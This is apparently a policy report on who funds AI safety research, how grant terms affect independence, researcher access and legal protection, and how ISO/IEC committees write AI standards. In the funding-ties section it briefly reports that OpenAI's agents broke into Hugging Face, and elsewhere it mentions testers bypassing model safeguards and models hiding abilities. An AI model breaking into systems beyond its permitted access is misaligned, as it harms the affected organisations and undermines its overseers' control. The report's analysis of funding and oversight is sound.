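The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the computer science research in American universities and lets researchers propose their own projects. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme funded jointly with two linked philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Applicants had to define safe behaviour for the system as a whole and give mathematical or experimental evidence that it would behave that way, not just improve its average performance. NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards later that year, and the last scheduled application deadline was in January 2024.

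Since then, safety researchers have mostly had to compete in broader NSF programmes on AI, computer security and trustworthy systems. NSF also supports large institutes. One of them, TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland, won $20 million from NSF and NIST in 2023 to study how public participation could make AI more trustworthy. This is safety research in a broad sense, but testers could not use it to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities. NSF does not report a separate total for AI safety, so any 2026 figure would depend on which of these projects one counts.

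The broader programmes have the advantage that a good proposal does not have to fit one agency's idea of safety. But they reserve no share of their money for safety projects, which will suffer when the whole budget shrinks, and that may happen soon. COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, reports in its *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, about 20% less than it has now. The president asked for a cut of nearly 55%, which would leave roughly $4 billion.

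The president's request would also close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The House bill neither supports nor rejects this. COSSA has an obvious interest in the directorate, but closing it would also affect AI safety research, because studies of how doctors rely on a diagnostic system, or how chatbots change what people believe, need psychologists and economists.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at both NSF and NIST, so the final cuts may be milder. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a large federal commitment to AI at a time when overall federal science funding is due to fall, but that money is for using AI in science. A laboratory's use of a model to search for better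 batteries counts as AI research in the budget, but will probably reveal nothing about whether the model is safe.

### Defence research and shared computing

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has funded work on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system will do what it should in the conditions where people will use it. Britain's ARIA has largely copied DARPA's method of running directed programmes.

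The GARD programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2020, studied defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it. The teams released testing software that anyone can use. A later programme, AI Quantified, looks for mathematical ways to guarantee what a model can and can't do. Another, SABER, is building a team of specialists who attack military AI systems to find their weak points. Defence money can produce public goods, as it did with GARD's tools, but the results of attacks on real military systems will mostly remain secret.

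In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA run a new programme with US CAISI and NSF on interpretability, the control of AI systems and their resistance to attack. These topics are central to safety research, and the plan was unusual in assigning them to three agencies with different strengths. The recommendation did not itself provide funding. The Department of Defense spreads its assurance work over many programmes and publishes no single total for it.

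The National AI Research Resource, which NSF leads, began as a pilot in 2024. It gives researchers and students access to computing, data and software from government agencies and companies. OpenAI initially offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the social effects of its models. Much of the resource supports other kinds of AI research, so its total value is a poor measure of safety spending.

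The pilot is becoming more permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NSF launched an operations centre in September to widen access. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, fears that otherwise only large companies will be able to do advanced AI research, and that they will do it behind closed doors. An official task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. That is far more than anyone has proposed for US CAISI, although the two would do different jobs.

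### Canada

Canada combines government research with grants. It launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, a research organisation funded by governments, foundations and companies, runs a separate programme for projects that researchers propose.

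CIFAR's programme had sixteen projects by February 2026, including four new ones attached to Britain's Alignment Project. Each of the four receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert support (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the C$1 million commitment would cover a second year for only two of the projects at the same rate.

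These grants are small, at C$165,000 (about £90,000) each, compared with an average of £450,000 in the Alignment Project as a whole, though some of the British grants may run for longer. Each would pay for one or two junior researchers, which suits theoretical work better than large experiments, and CIFAR seems to have chosen projects with that in mind.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, for example, will estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests. Testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing one. If they see none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million similar requests a day could still give up to about 3,000 dangerous answers. Statisticians have methods for estimating the probability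 of rare events, such as floods, with fewer trials, and Jiang plans to adapt these methods to language models. If this works, auditors could make much stronger claims about failure rates without running millions of tests.

Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, will ask whether further training can reliably correct a model that has developed bad behaviour after release, or whether developers need a more basic safeguard. At the University of Toronto, Zhijing Jin is applying game theory to groups of AI agents, and the physicist Yonatan Kahn plans to generate data from simulated particle physics. Researchers know exactly what produced Kahn's data, which they don't with ordinary text from the internet, so they can check whether a model has learned the true causes or only something that happens to predict well.

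### The European Union

The European Union can support safety research through grants, contracts for testing models, and public supercomputers. Its main grant programme, Horizon Europe, usually pays groups of universities, companies and institutes from several countries to work on a topic the European Commission specifies in advance. One such group is ELSA, a network on secure and safe AI led by the German research centre CISPA. The Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through Horizon Europe and a related digital programme, but this includes industrial robots and much else, and there is no separate figure for safety.

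The contracts are closer to what US CAISI does. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with safety. The work covered biological and other weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, wider social risks, and software for testing agents. Researchers with grants generally pursue their own questions and publish the answers, whereas contractors answer the buyer's questions and the buyer may keep some of the results confidential. Contracts make sense for a regulator preparing to investigate companies, but they may add less to public knowledge than grants.

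Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and can appoint independent experts to do so. The British and American institutes lack this power, so nine million euros spent by the AI Office might achieve more than a larger sum spent by an institute that has to request access. It is too early to know, because the power is only a few months old and depends on the Commission's willingness to use it.

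European public computing has grown quickly. By October 2025 the EU and its member states had chosen 19 sites for "AI Factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support. The sites are mainly meant to help start-ups and smaller companies build AI products. Safety researchers can apply for time on European machines, but as in Britain, they compete with all other applicants.

### Asia and Australia

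Several Asian governments have founded AI safety institutes inside existing organisations. This makes the institutes quick to set up, but their spending is hard to estimate from their hosts' budgets, which cover much besides safety. Japan's institute, set up in a government technology agency in February 2024, has concentrated on guides to testing and red teaming. South Korea opened one at ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, in November 2024.

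Singapore gave this role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million. That sum also covers work on privacy and other forms of digital trust. In January 2026 Singapore announced a plan to spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research up to 2030. Responsible AI is among the plan's priorities, but much of the money is for work unrelated to safety.

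In late 2025, Australia committed A$29.9 million to a new institute meant to test models and advise regulators. The sum is modest, but it is set aside for that work. Australia then joined the Alignment Project.

India's national AI budget sets out safety funding separately. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, has about ₹104 billion over five years for computing, start-ups, training and other purposes, of which ₹204.6 million, or about 0.2%, is for "Safe and Trusted AI". This money has gone to university projects on subjects such as reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and making models forget particular data. The safety institute that India announced in 2025 is a network of universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory.

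China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. The Shanghai laboratory, which has state support, publishes safety research but also develops its own models, so it is independent only when it tests another organisation's model. China does not publish its total spending on safety research, and the amount of published work is not a reliable way to estimate it.

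### Comparing public spending

The table gives the most useful figure for each funder. Only the figures for US CAISI, NIST and CIFAR's four grants are actual sums for 2026. The UK AISI figure comes from the Associated Press comparison, and many of the others are budgets that governments set when they created a programme.

| Funder | Amount | What the money pays for | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | In-house work | One year (2026) |
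| All AI work at NIST | At least $55 million | Mostly in-house work; includes US CAISI | One year (2026) |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Grants; includes private money | Multi-year (from 2023) |
| UK AISI | About $80 million | In-house work and some grants | One year |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | Grants; includes private money | Multi-year |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | In-house work and grants | Five years (from 2024) |
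| CIFAR's four Alignment Project grants | C$660,000 | Grants | One year (2026) |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million | Contracts | Multi-year (from 2025) |
| Singapore, Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Research centre; not only AI safety | Multi-year (from 2022) |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Mostly in-house work | Multi-year (from 2025) |
| India, Safe and Trusted AI | ₹204.6 million | Grants | Five years (from 2024) |
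| US defence, Horizon Europe, Japan, South Korea, China | No separate safety total | Mixed | – |

The amounts in the column can't be meaningfully added, even after converting the currencies, because some money would count twice and some of it is private. US CAISI's $10 million is part of NIST's $55 million, and the four Canadian grants are part of both Canada's own programme and the British-led project. Dividing a five-year budget by five gives an average, but new institutes usually spend less in their first year than in their last.

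The amounts also pay for different things. A government institute's budget has to cover salaries, offices, secure computers and briefings for ministers, whereas a university grant may cover little more than two researchers because the university already provides the building. The figures may leave out free computing. Governments define "safety" differently too. India's figure includes detecting deepfakes, while much of the American centre's testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

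Comparisons within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries. India's 0.2% is informative because the same government drew up both figures at the same time. The American centre's $10 million is also informative because it stayed the same for three years while the models the centre had to test became far more capable.

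## Private money and the independence of safety research

Private donors now commit far more money to AI safety research than governments do, and most of it comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training researchers and starting organisations). Its 2026 total is on track to pass $1 billion, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A billion dollars is about 12 times UK AISI's annual budget and 100 times US CAISI's. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

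The ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because a philanthropist may count a three-year grant in full in the year it is promised, while government budgets are mostly annual. But even if Coefficient Giving paid out its $1 billion over three years, it would spend about four times as much each year as UK AISI.

### The largest private funders

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has given away more than $5 billion but has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple rely on Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, to find and assess projects.

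The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his giving. Its evaluators recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*), and it expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects in early 2025. It also supports groups jointly with other funders, including FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that counts it among the principal supporters behind more than $30 million of commitments (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

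The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of OpenAI, could become larger than any of these. Its first grants after it took that name went to more than 200 nonprofits and totalled $40.5 million, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). They paid for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, not safety research. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The foundation wants its model safety money to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research.

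| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3 million recommended | $20–40 million expected | Mostly AI, with some other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | No comparable total | One programme |
| OpenAI Foundation | $40.5 million | Over $130 million being finalised | Community groups in 2025; AI resilience in 2026 |

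Coefficient Giving accounts for more than four-fifths of the 2026 funding in this table. Smaller funders tend to specialize. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

Companies' own programmes are mostly smaller still, and they often pay in credits. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project was generous by comparison. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains the gift by arguing that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading laboratories.

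All these totals depend heavily on what the funder counts as safety. For 2024, Transformer put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight at roughly $12 million. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* cites about $50 million for technical AI safety, and the funder's own new total is $168 million because it includes security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient Giving measured all three years the same way, so the growth from 2024 to 2026 is real, but comparing its $1 billion with a government grant scheme requires knowing how much of it pays for research.

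### One grant to Resolution

The scale of private funding is easier to judge from a single grant. Resolution is a nonprofit that opened in June 2026 under Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI. It works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, and it plans to have AI systems do part of the reasoning. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in July that Coefficient Giving had committed $160 million to it. Resolution confirms the sum and says that $108 million is a base, while the other $52 million depends on whether it can hire and how much computing it needs.

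UK AISI put the Alignment Project's first round at £27 million, or about $36 million. Resolution, a new organisation, could receive more than four times as much as the project's 60 grantees together, or three times as much if it never earns the conditional part of its funding.

Private money also moves faster. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while applicants to the Alignment Project waited up to five months between the closing date and the public announcement. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. That speed is an advantage, but it also means a few people decide what much of the field works on.

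The public and private efforts compete for the same specialists. Resolution promises pay well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, and Irving came from a government institute that MPs already worried might struggle to keep its experts. A large private grant can therefore increase safety research overall while leaving the state with fewer people who can check it.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later. A sole funder has influence at renewal time even if it never interferes, because the researchers know it will review their application.

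### What makes a grant independent

Whether a grant leaves researchers independent of AI developers depends on who picks the research question, who can block publication, who controls access to the model, and whose wealth depends on the company under study. Outsiders can check all four from contracts and public records, which is easier than judging motives.

Funders differ considerably in how much they decide what gets studied. Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants were for "general support", so recipients could decide how to use them. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* invited technical work, with particular emphasis on the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Coefficient Giving's staff have since become more active, encouraging groups to submit bigger plans and helping to create organisations they think should exist. This pushes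 research towards the risks the funder considers most important, but not obviously towards any company's interest.

A funder with a stake in the answer can influence which questions get studied. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announced grants to 14 projects run by independent organisations. The grants were meant to fulfil a promise to help others test, challenge and build on policy ideas that OpenAI had published in April 2026. The grantees may well conclude that the ideas are bad, but OpenAI chose the starting point, so policies it never proposed are less likely to be studied.

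A contract can specify who controls publication. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children, on terms under which the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. Every company grant should include this condition, since an honest funder has very little to lose by it.

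A funder's financial interest in the results is harder to address by contract. The OpenAI Foundation's resources come from a 26% stake in OpenAI, according to Granted AI, a firm that writes about grants. If a grantee finds a serious fault in OpenAI's models and the share price falls, the foundation has less to give. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation's head of AI resilience, Wojciech Zaremba, is an OpenAI co-founder who was still working for the company when the foundation announced his new role. These ties do not prove that the foundation would avoid research that is awkward for OpenAI, but they mean that its funding is not independent of the company in the way a government grant usually would be.

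Coefficient Giving has a weaker tie, to Anthropic. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site, reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, so any profit from those shares now goes to the causes they support rather than to them personally. People also move between the two organisations. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) publicly announced that he was leaving the funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. The general worry is that grantmakers who might later want a job at a developer have a reason not to annoy it.

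These ties do not always favour the company under study. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which Coefficient Giving staff recently recommended giving more than $70 million over two years. Any influence from shares in Anthropic would push that work towards harsh findings about a competitor. Checking the ties for each study makes more sense than labelling a funder independent or captured in general.

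### What company money does to findings

Medicine has the best evidence on whether industry funding changes conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

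The usual checks of quality would not have caught this. Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The difference must come from something else. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a low dose of a good one, choose the outcome on which its drug does best, or not report trials that fail. Part of the difference may not be bias, since companies probably invest in products that look promising.

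Selective publication is easier to demonstrate. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the American drug regulator's files on 74 trials with what journals published. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative or doubtful. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the regulator had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

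Turner and colleagues could work this out only because the regulator had a list of trials that companies had started. No public register lists the safety tests that AI developers start, so nobody can calculate how many disappointing results go unpublished. A register would probably do more to expose selective publication than more conflict-of-interest declarations would, and a standards body could specify what it should contain.

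Studies of company funding in AI research have so far shown more about how common it is than about its effects. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI academics whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. It did not measure whether the funded academics reached conclusions more favorable to those companies than their colleagues did.

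Funders could plausibly bias safety research through the choice of scorer, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell found can drastically change a safety test's result. A funder who chose the scorer could influence the result without falsifying anything, just as a drug company can influence a trial by choosing which drug to compare its own against. A good test of funding bias would have groups with different funders assess the same models and register their scoring rules beforehand.

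The medical results apply most directly when a company pays for research on its own product. They are a strong reason for caution about grants from developers, a fairly strong one about grants from the OpenAI Foundation, and a much weaker one about grants from donors who own some shares in one of several developers.

### Whether pooled funds solve the problem

Defenders of private money reply that donors can pool their money and let someone else choose the projects. No single donor then controls a researcher, and a researcher who upsets one donor can still turn to the others. How well this works depends on how much control the donors give up.

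The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly separates choosing grantees from funding them, but the funder makes the final decision. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. An evaluator might judge a group's first $100,000 very valuable and its fifth $100,000 much less so. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, was the round's only funder. He chose how much to defer to each evaluator, software combined the estimates, and he could adjust the final amounts.

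Evaluators in a small field often have ties to the groups they assess. Two of the twelve, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from their own panel, and nearly all the rest came from a separate one, so the division into panels seems to have somewhat reduced the conflict of interest. Three evaluators remained anonymous, which may let them judge frankly but prevents outsiders from checking their ties.

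The fund's matching pledges may help more, because they give organisations a reason to find other donors before they come to depend on one. Almost $10 million of the fund's recommendations would be paid only if the recipients raised money elsewhere. For METR, this condition applied to $428,000 of the $548,000 recommended.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, pools information more than money. Paid evaluators assess projects, and donors who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Donors keep full control, commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors allocate to them, so an evaluator who recommends research that donors dislike may earn less. The platform may help donors spend their money well, but it does not make evaluators or researchers independent of them.

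The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, shows that a stricter design can work. It studies air pollution with roughly equal funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and neither side chooses the projects. Industry had attacked a famous study linking fine particles to early deaths, but the institute's reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed it. An AI fund on this model would need donors to commit money for several years without a veto over projects or reports. The Alignment Project only partly fits this model, because its funders had a say in the scoring.

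Pooling donations also does little to offset financial interests that the donors share. A fund with three donors is not much more independent than a fund with one if all three have their wealth in AI companies.

### Access as a second kind of dependence

A researcher whose funding creates no conflict of interest may still need a developer's permission to do the work. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the researcher inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it. Developers can also share information from outside the model, such as training records and internal test results.

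Researchers can answer different questions at each level of access. Prompts can show whether a model refuses to explain how to make a poison. The probabilities may show that it came close to answering. With access to the internal calculations, a researcher can look for signs that the model recognised the prompt as a test. Retraining can show how easily somebody could remove the refusal. Only the training records would show that the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

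Most outside researchers have black-box access to the leading models because anyone can buy it. Company credits lower the price of this access but don't give researchers any more access to a model's internals. Researchers who want white-box access usually turn to open-weight models, and Thinking Machines' grants are for this kind of work. The research is valuable, but open models still trail the best closed ones, so the findings may not hold for the models that worry governments most.

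Developers can withdraw researchers' access to their models. When they retire an old model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it, and they can also suspend a user's account. Their terms of use commonly forbid people to bypass safeguards, which researchers have to attempt to find out whether the safeguards work. In late 2023, Reid Southen, a film concept artist, found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. The company banned his account, and banned him again when he opened others. A nonprofit with a $70 million grant can withstand the loss of access, but a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one company's model probably can't, and may choose a less risky topic.

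### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

American law adds to the risk because a company could sue a tester for breach of contract, or under computer-misuse or copyright law. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer-misuse statute. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether "security" covers a study of bias or deception. Researchers also asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' problems came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the rule. It agreed that the research mattered and suggested Congress or other agencies might act.

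*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. More than 350 people, many of them researchers, signed an open letter in support. Several leading developers already offered some legal protection to people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but this does little to help researchers whose accounts have been suspended.

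The main objection is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher, and a company that sees hundreds of attempts to extract instructions for a weapon cannot tell the two apart from the prompts alone. Longpre and colleagues proposed letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers on the company's behalf, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Vetting deals with most of the objection but excludes people who belong to no institution, such as Southen. An appeal would help them, but only after they had been suspended.

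The European Union has gone furthest in putting this into practice. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators who publish their findings. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's policy for reporting flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

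On paper, the code includes both promises that Longpre and colleagues called for, as well as the right to publish. But the companies write the criteria for choosing evaluators, the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute, and a company can avoid the duty if it can show that a model is similar to one already proven safe. The code protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

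American states have mostly protected insiders. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, shields certain employees who report serious dangers but gives outside researchers no similar protection. A short statute covering vetted testers would cost the government almost nothing and might do more for independent research than several million dollars in grants.

### What a fall in AI share prices would do

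Donors are about to become more dependent on AI companies. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The company's pledge alone would be worth about $75 billion at that valuation. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, with Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the main channels. Only part of this would go to AI safety.

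*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is starting to depend on how highly investors value the companies under scrutiny. That is right about future growth in funding, but less true of the funding so far, much of which comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people who know the field how likely the leading developers are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are informal opinions, but a one-in-ten chance of losing most of its income would worry any organisation hiring staff on long contracts.

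A fall in AI share prices would affect funders differently. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience. Its 26% stake in OpenAI covers that as long as the company is worth at least about $96 billion. OpenAI could therefore fall by 80% from any value above roughly $480 billion and the foundation could still keep its promise on paper, though selling so many shares in a collapsing market would be difficult. A donor with $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, would have $5.2 billion left if those shares fell by 80%. If the donor gave away a tenth each year, annual giving would drop from $1 billion to $520 million.

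Grantees would not have to return money they had already received, because it came from honestly earned shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* contrasts this with the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, after which some charities had to give back grants because the money had come from a fraud. New organisations would suffer first, while groups with multi-year agreements would have time to adjust. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has a three-year renewal worth $68 million, for example.

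One of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That holds if the crash happens because the technology disappoints. But it could also happen because competition wipes out profits or lenders lose patience, and then the models would keep improving while the money for checking them ran out. Developers short of cash would probably also cut their own safety teams.

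Donors can reduce the danger by selling some of their AI shares while prices are high and paying grants in advance. Governments could help independent researchers most by keeping public grants steady in years when other funders cut theirs. However, another of Chen's respondents had heard Anthropic employees predict that an AI slowdown would drag down the whole economy, and public budgets with it.

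## How international and national bodies write AI standards

ISO and IEC jointly run SC 42, a committee of member countries that does much of the work of turning AI research into agreed standards. Companies or individual engineers can join some other standards bodies directly, and in China the state has the final say on standards.

### The joint committee

SC 42 is part of the joint committee on information technology of ISO, which covers most industries, and IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan 2022* (2022) lists 35 participating countries, which must vote, and 15 observers, which receive the documents and may comment. Each participating country has one vote, so Malta's counts as much as China's. ANSI, a private American organisation, provides the secretariat. Wael Diab, an American, has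 chaired SC 42 from the start, but the chair has no vote and must set national interests aside.

The committee's output has grown quickly. In 2022 it had published 14 documents and was working on 29 more. ISO now lists more than 40 published documents and nearly 50 in progress.

### From proposal to publication

A single rulebook for ISO and IEC came into force on 5 October 2026. ISO (2026) told its members that the rulebook replaces several optional timetables with one time limit, which requires a project to reach its final vote within 36 months of joining the work programme. A committee can ask for one extension of up to 12 months for a full international standard. ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that misses its deadline.

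*Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the stages of making a standard. A country, or one of a few other authorised bodies, starts by submitting a form explaining why the standard is needed. One proposal to SC 42, on the risks of generative AI, pointed out that no standard defined which risks each company involved should handle, and that it is inefficient to assign a company risks it cannot control. Members then vote, usually over 12 weeks, though the chair can shorten this to eight. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts. Requiring experts stops countries from approving work that nobody intends to do.

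The experts write a working draft in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. When they agree on a text, it goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and countries have eight to 16 weeks to comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may circulate several drafts before the chair decides that there is consensus. If the experts already agree, the chair can skip this stage.

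ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, and an objector has a right to be heard but no veto. The committee's leaders have a lot of discretion to decide, case by case, whether an objection comes from an important enough interest, although the losing side can appeal.

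The enquiry draft comes next. Every ISO and IEC member country can vote on it, including those outside the committee, and the vote lasts 12 weeks. To pass, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 21 participating countries vote in favour, nine vote against and no other country votes, the draft has 70% support but fails because 30% of all votes are negative. With ten more votes in favour from countries outside the committee, the negative share falls to 22.5% and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical reason do not count.

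If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and countries vote on a final draft for six weeks, under the same approval thresholds. Nobody can make technical changes at this point, and publication should follow within six weeks of approval.

The three votes and the shortest round of comments take 38 weeks in total. But a project that used its extension and every other allowance could take more than four and a half years from the opening of the first vote to publication.

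Committees can also choose to write a technical specification, which suits a subject that is still developing. It skips the enquiry vote and needs only the support of two-thirds of the participating countries in a single eight-week vote, so fewer countries examine it. More than a third of SC 42's unfinished projects are technical specifications, including the one on testing systems that generate text from prompts.

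From May 2027, ISO committees will have to review each published standard before its "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay the same. This date can be up to five years away for a first edition and up to 12 years away each time the committee confirms the text. A committee can start a revision earlier, but a revision goes through most of the same stages as a new standard. For example, SC 42 published its standard on AI terminology in 2022, and ISO still lists an amendment on generative AI as under development. For urgent questions, certifiers and laboratories can now request a clarification of a published standard. The responsible group should answer within four weeks of accepting the request, but it can't change any requirement.

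### Where 40 months went

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how organisations manage their AI work, took almost 40 months to develop. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists the dates of its start, enquiry draft and publication. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2021* (2021) shows that the text was a committee draft by late September 2021. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), appeared two years later.

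| Date | Stage | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2020 | Work begins | 0 |
| By late September 2021 | Committee draft | 13 |
| 9 November 2022 | Enquiry draft | 26 |
| 22 September 2023 | Final draft released | 37 |
| 6 October to 1 December 2023 | Final vote | 37 to 39 |
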